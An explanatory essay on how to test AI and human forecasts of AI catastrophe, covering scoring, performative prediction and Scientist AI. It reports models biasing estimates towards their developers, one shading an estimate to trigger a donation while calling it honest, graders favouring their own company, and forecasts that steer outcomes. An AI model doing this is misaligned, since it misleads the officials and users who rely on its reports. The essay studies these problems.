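Each score also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as the historical frequency, last year's figure or a market price. A forecaster who knows only that a type of event happens 5% of the time can answer 5% every time and expect a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent next to the superforecasters' 0.096 on ForecastBench.

Finally, the institute should report how uncertain the result is. It should run the model several times, since Alur and colleagues found that scores varied noticeably from run to run even with 1,610 questions. It should group questions that depend on the same event when calculating the margin of error, because forty questions about the consequences of one cyberattack provide little more evidence than one question. It should also publish how many rare events happened, since one more or one fewer can change which forecaster scores better.

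## Checking forecasts of events that have never happened

The test of AI incident forecasts for 2028 works because some incidents will probably happen, but forecasts of human extinction can't be checked that way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments shouldn't rely on extinction forecasts. When they reissued the essay there in 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

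### What a forecaster can show a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a forecast to someone who doubts it. A car insurer can point to past accidents among a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the insurer's estimate by 20%. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro belongs to wider classes, such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

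A reliable theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust from its impact to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasts assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is a much weaker foundation and has no bearing on loss of control.

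That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. Their written reasons were mostly speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, concedes that such wide disagreement suggests the forecasters are inaccurate, but notes that averages of many noisy forecasts have been fairly accurate in other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that averaging doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

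### Can anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

A good track record could still give people a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her number. Narayanan and Kapoor try to rule this out with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect the second forecaster's exaggeration.

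The numbers are this large mainly because of the contest's design. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects the gap between their scores far more than skill does, and they disagree only about the 1% of events whose true chance is below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events in that 1%, about 1,400 questions would be enough for the log score.

Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of them happens, the log scores favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

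Researchers can test whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events in general. That test can't show whether she overestimates the probability of extinction by AI, because she might forecast epidemics and bank failures well and know nothing useful about superintelligence. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, we wouldn't believe someone who predicted an alien landing just because she had been good at forecasting elections.

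### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if every estimate of the risk is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, asks how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of risk estimates the policies they favour are compatible with. Answering either question requires at least rough probabilities.

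Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for deciding whether to ban something, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for a disaster, because doing nothing can also cause harm if the risk turns out to be high.

Hickman also argues that forecasts can be useful when past cases are a poor guide. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By February 11 they had raised it to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is only one success, and wars are much more common than extinctions, but the forecasters had no obvious base rate to use.

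The two sides also agree on a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Hickman thinks extinction forecasts are mainly valuable for identifying what might come before a catastrophe. Neither position settles whether observable evidence can distinguish better forecasts of catastrophe from worse ones. Researchers have proposed several partial tests that, like Lorenz and Fritz's conditions for simulated Delphi panels, can provide evidence against a forecaster but can't prove her right.

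### Trusting whoever was right before

The simplest test is accuracy on questions that have already resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's case for AIRO relies on it.

The 2022 tournament is the best evidence on whether this works for people. Its superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results show that their relative accuracy varied by subject. The experts did better on four measures of AI progress, including the Mathematical Olympiad. They had given what happened an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts did worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts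 had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

The experts, who also gave the higher extinction forecasts, expected faster progress in both fields. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy, so which group's extinction forecasts seem more credible depends on which field is used to check them.

The test may have been too weak to reveal a link between individuals' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the lack of an observed link doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere gave higher estimates of AI risk than the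 average superforecaster, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even if one group proves clearly more accurate, its skill may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. Alur and colleagues note that superforecasters who excel in one field don't necessarily excel in others. A model that passes this test has shown that it can gather evidence where it exists and weigh it sensibly, but its judgement about superintelligence remains untested.

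### Predicting a laboratory trial

Forecasting questions closer to the feared disaster might be more informative. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research.

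In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted. The table gives median forecasts of the success rate.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
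| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. But there were only about five successes in one group and four in the other, so a few more or fewer would have noticeably changed how accurate each forecaster looked.

Before they knew the results, the forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for everyone and 0.18% for the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among the 15, since the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The 15 included ten superforecasters and no virologists, so their lower median may reflect their backgrounds rather than their understanding of the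 trial.

Learning the results led some people to change their estimates, but not by much. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

It makes sense that the trial didn't separate the forecasters more, because an epidemic also depends on how many people would try to cause one, which pathogen they could obtain, and how quickly health authorities would respond. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%. A forecaster who predicts such trials well probably understands how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, but the other steps to an epidemic need separate tests.

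### Extending the curve from smaller disasters

Another approach is to do for AI what astronomers do for asteroids and estimate the frequency of huge disasters from smaller ones. Harford hopes that the smaller losses on AIRO's scale will make this possible. The simplest version assumes that frequency falls as a power of size:

yearly frequency of events killing at least N people = f × (N / 1,000)⁻ᵃ

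Here f is the yearly frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people, and the exponent a determines how quickly larger events become rarer. As an invented example, suppose f is 2% for AI disasters. A disaster that killed 800 million people would be 800,000 times as large as one that killed 1,000.

If a is 0.5, the frequency falls by a factor of about 894 (the square root of 800,000), from 2% to about 2 in 100,000 a year. If a is 0.8, it falls by a factor of about 53,000, to about 4 in 10 million a year. The second estimate is almost 60 times lower than the first, although both use the same data on how often smaller disasters occur.

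Measuring the exponent a precisely would take data on many disasters. Suppose researchers had recorded five, which killed 1,200, 1,500, 2,500, 6,000 and 20,000 people. The standard estimate of a is the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of N/1,000, or 5/6.29 ≈ 0.8. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 1.63. Across that range, the yearly frequency of the largest disaster goes from 6 in 10,000 down to 5 in a trillion. If disasters were recorded at a rate of 2% a year, it would take 250 years on average to record five.

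The curve must also keep the same shape at sizes nobody has observed. A large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, but an AI that escaped human control might cause harm in a completely different way from a faulty medical system. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there have been too few deaths from AI to fit a reliable trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

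The formula is more useful for examining existing forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to the smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion) and a 2% chance to a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. If both rates are constant, the smaller event is about 48 times as frequent, although its death threshold is 16 million times lower. This implies an exponent of about 0.23, so a disaster ten times as deadly is only about 40% rarer. The exponent would be lower for deaths alone, because the money threshold makes the smaller event easier to reach.

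The experts can defend such a flat curve if they think the worst disasters would have a different cause, such as loss of control. But in that case, smaller disasters provide little evidence about the worst ones. A sceptic who relies on the scarcity of small AI disasters must argue that the worst ones would have no separate cause.

Researchers could ask a language model to forecast events that kill at least 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people, and then a tenth of humanity. If the exponent dropped sharply at the last step, they could ask the model what new cause accounts for the change. Accurate forecasts at the lower thresholds would support its estimate of the risk from ordinary accidents and attacks, but they would not test its estimate for the new cause.

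### Early indicators

A forecaster who thinks catastrophe is likely should be able to name events that would probably happen first. Some of them might happen, or fail to happen, within a year or two. She can also say in advance how much each outcome would change her forecast, which makes it harder to explain away the result afterwards.

Hickman gives an invented example in which one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a second puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the first would raise her extinction forecast to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%.

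The attack would be strong evidence for the second person's view of cyberattacks. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour her view by 80 to 1. If no attack came, they should favour the first person's view by about 5 to 1. Neither result would show how likely a power cut is to lead to extinction.

The first person's numbers also contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it give a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by that route alone. That is ten times her stated total of 1 in a million, so at least one of her numbers must be wrong. Hickman's essay doesn't mention this, which suggests that such contradictions are easy to overlook. The second person's numbers are consistent provided she would lower her forecast to 9.2% if no attack occurred.

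Real indicators can resolve earlier than forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to do so only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025.

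The indicator was a good test of how well people predicted AI capabilities, and most of them failed it. It didn't test the claim that the epidemic risk would be five times as high, but it made it possible to check whether estimates would rise as the experts had said. A later survey suggests that they may not have. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave their median of 0.3% for a slightly broader outbreak question after o3 had already reached the level that was supposed to imply 1.5%.

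The two panels had different members, and the second may have put less weight on a written test all along. The experts in the first may also have changed their minds about what the test measures once a model had passed it. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people again after the indicator resolves. They can run the same check on language models when AIRO's ECI forecast resolves in March 2027, if the old model versions are still available. A match between the models' new forecasts and their earlier conditional forecasts would show that the conditional forecasts describe how the models respond to evidence, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

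### Predicting another panel

Researchers can also replace the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

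Other strategies can succeed too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. Careful research would lead them to 500 million and a quick internet search to 100 million. They would also win if they all answered 100 million, or all answered zero. If everyone knows that one of them always does the research, only 500 million is a safe choice. The method therefore depends on forecasters who are known to be conscientious.

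An experiment in June 2021 gave encouraging results. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of the month. They told one group that bonuses would go to the most accurate forecasters, another that bonuses would go to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and a third that nobody would score their forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups had almost identical median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, while the unscored group had −0.34. The group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better on a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave.

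The superforecasters on the panel scored −0.87, far better than any of the groups. Trying to predict their forecasts was therefore nearly the same as trying to predict the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong.

Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 1%, but the panel's members have all read the same alarming report and their median is 5%. A forecaster who says 5% gets a perfect score, while one who says 1% loses points. A complacent panel would instead reward forecasts that are too low. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters might adjust their answers to suit biased colleagues, and recommend using panels with strong track records. But a track record on elections and oil prices can't show that a panel is unbiased about extinction, so this remedy depends on forecasting skill carrying over from one subject to the other, and the other tests don't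 settle whether it does.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives this as one of three reasons for preferring the superforecasters' estimates to the experts'. This is fairly weak support, because people with conventional views may find it easier to predict what others believe, whether or not those views are correct.

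Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians are now obvious numbers for everyone to copy. A future panel could therefore agree more closely than the last one without having learned anything about AI.

Language models would make this problem much worse. The 241 models in Kauk's survey gave such similar answers that one model could predict another's quite well by giving its own. Its high score would mainly reflect what both models had learned from the same text. A panel of people whose forecasts have never been published would be harder for a model to copy, though the people and the model could still make the same error.

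Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only slightly, and only one to five years ahead, because so many lives could be at stake. Over that period, researchers can also check the method by including questions that will resolve and seeing whether the forecasters who best predict the panel's forecasts are also closest to the outcomes. The tournament collected both kinds of forecast, so its questions for 2030 should allow this check.

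## When a forecast changes what it predicts, or the forecaster has a stake

Every check so far assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That is true of an asteroid's path, but a government that believes a warning about AI may act on it and make the disaster less likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A forecast can also make itself false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

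### The only figure that comes true

Suppose the yearly risk of some AI disaster is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and any published forecast prompts precautions that reduce the risk by half the published figure. If an institute publishes 20%, the risk falls to 10%. If it publishes 10% the next year, people take fewer precautions and the risk is 15%. A published figure p comes true only if it equals the risk that remains after people have reacted to it:

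p = 20% − p/2, which gives p = 13.3%

An institute that always publishes the previous year's actual risk would eventually converge on that forecast, publishing 20%, then 10%, 15%, 12.5%, 13.75% and so on. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it is the best one for the conditions it creates.

If people react more strongly, the forecasts may never settle. Suppose precautions reduce the risk by the whole published figure. A forecast of 10% would then come true, but an institute that started at 20% and kept updating its forecast would alternate between 20% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own predictions leads to a stable point if the model's influence is small enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this to some cases of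 strong influence, if the data also contain a small stable signal.

It may also be impossible to publish a correct forecast. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A government rule can break that condition. Suppose a government bans an AI system whenever the published risk is 10% or more, and the ban cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high because it triggers the ban, and any lower forecast is too low because it doesn't.

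### Scoring a warning that people heeded

Suppose the institute publishes 100 separate warnings, each giving a 20% chance of disaster, and people heed all of them as in the first example. About ten disasters happen instead of twenty. On a calibration test, the institute appears to have overstated the risk twofold, although 20% was the right figure for a world without warnings.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also stops rewarding honest forecasts. Publishing 13.3%, which matches the resulting risk, has an expected score of 0.116. Publishing 22.5% reduces the risk to 8.75% and has an expected score of 0.099, the lowest possible. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the disaster rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

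Steering happens to make the world safer in this example, but it can also make it more dangerous. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to build advanced AI. If the published chance of a race is below 50%, they stay calm and the real chance is 20%. If it is 50% or more, each assumes the other will race, and the real chance is 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both match the real chance, but their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0475, and lower is better. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy, as measured by this score, would therefore publish 95% and make a race more likely.

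Calibration tests wouldn't catch this, because both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass very strict calibration tests on the outcomes it causes and still have the largest possible average error. Similarly, in medicine, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem.

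Researchers can test whether a language model steers in this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that favours predictions it can easily make come true should predict simple experiments. Researchers would then repeat the question, but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. If it predicts simple experiments only in the first case, it is probably steering.

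### Forecasts with and without action

An institute can avoid much of the confusion by publishing two probabilities of disaster, such as 20% if nobody acts and 10% if the government adopts a particular set of safeguards. If the government then acts and no disaster happens, that doesn't count against the warning. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends this kind of wording because an unconditional prediction of disaster might cause panic or resignation and so help bring the disaster about.

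But it doesn't confirm the warning either, since nobody sees what would have happened without the safeguards. For common harms, an experiment can estimate this. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. Suppose a model gives each of 400 hospitals a 20% chance of a break-in by AI-assisted hackers this year. Researchers could warn a random half of them. If the 20% is right and a warning halves the risk, about 40 of the unwarned hospitals and 20 of the warned ones would have a break-in.

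A sealed forecast, which the forecaster registers but nobody reads until the outcome is known, can't influence events, so ordinary scoring methods fairly test the forecaster's skill. But it also warns nobody, and few people would agree to withhold a warning about serious harm.

A conditional forecast also has to estimate the effect of acting, not just reflect the circumstances in which governments tend to act. The forecasting company FutureSearch added a feature for explicitly causal forecasts after seeing this problem raised in a draft of Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

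### Do models favour the companies that built them?

All four of AIRO's models at launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose conduct affects the risk the models were forecasting. A human expert employed by either company would have to declare a conflict of interest.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. It found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies', but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means entirely favourable answers about xAI and entirely unfavourable ones about the other companies.

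One of the most lopsided answers came from DeepSeek v4 Pro, when a user asked about a news article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. The user wanted to know whether the accusation was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no and added that OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over data.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probability forecast, whereas Finke and Casper scored discussions. In the test, a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions that they may invest in a particular AI company. The choice of company shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when it was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely included an admission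 that the estimate was biased.

Claude models also favoured Anthropic on a question closer to AI risk forecasting. The user shows the model a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI using language models. The name of the tagged company should again make no difference to the answer. This time the models mostly did not disclose the bias in their reasoning.

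Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals, and they describe many of the biases as small. But other kinds of preferences shifted estimates too. In one test, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and said that an estimate of no more than 40 million would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly calling it honest. Risk models such as SaferAI's depend on similar rough estimates. An AI model could raise these estimates if it favours safety regulation, or lower them if it favours its developer.

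Favouritism can also affect how models judge one another's work. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents answers to grade, all written by one model but labelled as coming from several. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two data sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Anyone who uses a model to choose between other models' forecasts should therefore remove the names first.

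### Swapping the names

A researcher can look for the same bias in risk forecasts by describing an incident, asking for the chance that the company responsible will cause a much larger one, and changing only the company's name. But real companies differ, so a gap between the two answers may be justified. Comparing models from rival developers helps with this. Suppose two models give these invented forecasts:

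| | Risk from Anthropic | Risk from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 4% | 7% |
| OpenAI's model | 5% | 6% |

Both models rate Anthropic as safer, which may be correct. But the gap is three points for Anthropic's model and one point for OpenAI's, which suggests that at least one of them is biased towards its developer. The table doesn't show which one. If models from several other developers also put the gap at about one point, the bias is more likely to be in Anthropic's model.

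AIRO's published forecasts show no simple pattern of this kind. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate for 2050, but Anthropic's other model gave an estimate at least three times as high.

Name swaps can't reveal a bias that all developers share, such as a tendency to play down the dangers of AI. Developers could look for such a bias by comparing each model's risk estimates before and after post-training. If post-training lowered estimates of AI risk much more than estimates of other risks, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

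A misaligned model could also misreport the risk from AI for reasons that have nothing to do with its developer.

### A forecaster without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a forecaster meant to have no stake in the outcome. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

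Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth as much weight. The inference machine then takes the weighted average of the theories' predictions. If a theory with 70% of the weight implies a 1% chance of disaster and another with 30% implies a 20% chance, the forecast is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term goal to persist.

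The design also separates "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". A Scientist AI is supposed to treat the estimates of extinction risk in its training text as facts about the people who wrote them, and to infer the best explanation for why they wrote them, rather than repeat the estimates.

For forecasts that bring themselves about, the 2025 proposal suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the example at the start of this section, the system would answer 20%. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also lets the system predict the effects of publishing a given answer. If several answers would each come true if published, as in the example of the two countries, separate code that people can audit chooses among them by stated criteria.

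Training must never reward the system for the consequences of its answers. This rules out keeping whichever version has the best record on live questions, as forecasting companies would naturally do. If published forecasts influence events, that choice can favour a version that steers events towards its predictions. Live questions are otherwise the best test of skill, so developers would need to keep the forecasts sealed or choose questions that the forecasts can't affect.

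### What exists so far, and the objections

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, with $30 million in funding according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument for the design but doesn't present a working forecaster. It lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it.

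Its central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that do equally well in training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured the real values. The formula is only as reassuring as Bengio and colleagues' arguments that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

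The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, then taking the predicted action. The system might also have beliefs that it can't put into words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge their design only partly addresses.

I think the most important limitation for forecasts of catastrophe is that a Scientist AI could be far wrong for lack of evidence, even though it would have no reason to slant its answer. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. If the data fit a theory in which AI is harmless about as well as one in which it escapes control, the forecast will depend mostly on which theory takes fewer bits to state.

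Bengio also wants to use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted chance of harm is too high. He says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. Small errors in small probabilities would matter a lot in this role. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action whose predicted chance of harm is above 1 in 1,000. An agent that took 10,000 actions just below this limit would cause about ten harmful events even if every forecast were right, and about a hundred if the forecasts were ten times too low.

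### Who uses AI forecasts

Some customers already pay for AI forecasts. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic says some customers use its system when making trading decisions. Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, and FutureSearch expects customers to use forecasts to decide which medical treatments to fund. These accounts come from companies with something to sell, and they don't show whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions.

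Astral Codex Ten reports that Google DeepMind once asked human superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models. Machine forecasts would make this cheap enough to do for every release, but a company that used its own model to make them would face the conflict of interest described above.

The evidence on whether people rely too heavily on machine forecasts is mostly indirect. Finke and Casper cite experiments in which AI persuaded people more effectively than other people did, and in which models' views influenced users. An Astral Codex Ten post predicts that the public will accept a figure like 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, because science fiction has taught them to imagine AI thinking in precise numbers. But people may also ignore forecasts they dislike. The post's author asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI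 down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, which his movement is working towards. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that dismissing their answers looked bad.

An experiment could directly measure how much officials rely on AI forecasts. Researchers would give officials a realistic decision and a forecast, telling some that the forecast came from an AI and others that it came from a human panel. In each group, a random subset would get a faulty forecast of 20%, with a visible mistake in its written reasoning, and the rest would get a sound forecast of 2%. Officials who relied on the forecast sensibly would notice the mistake and discount the 20%. If those who thought it came from an AI discounted it less than the others did, they would be trusting the AI too much.

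Officials who rely on an AI forecast, even a perfectly accurate one, can also miss the benefits of making their own. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares this to having a language model write an essay, which spares the user the thinking that drafting requires. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A ministry could keep some of this benefit by having officials write down their own probability and reasons before they see the AI's forecast. This would also keep the AI's number from anchoring theirs, and over time the ministry would learn which to trust on which questions.
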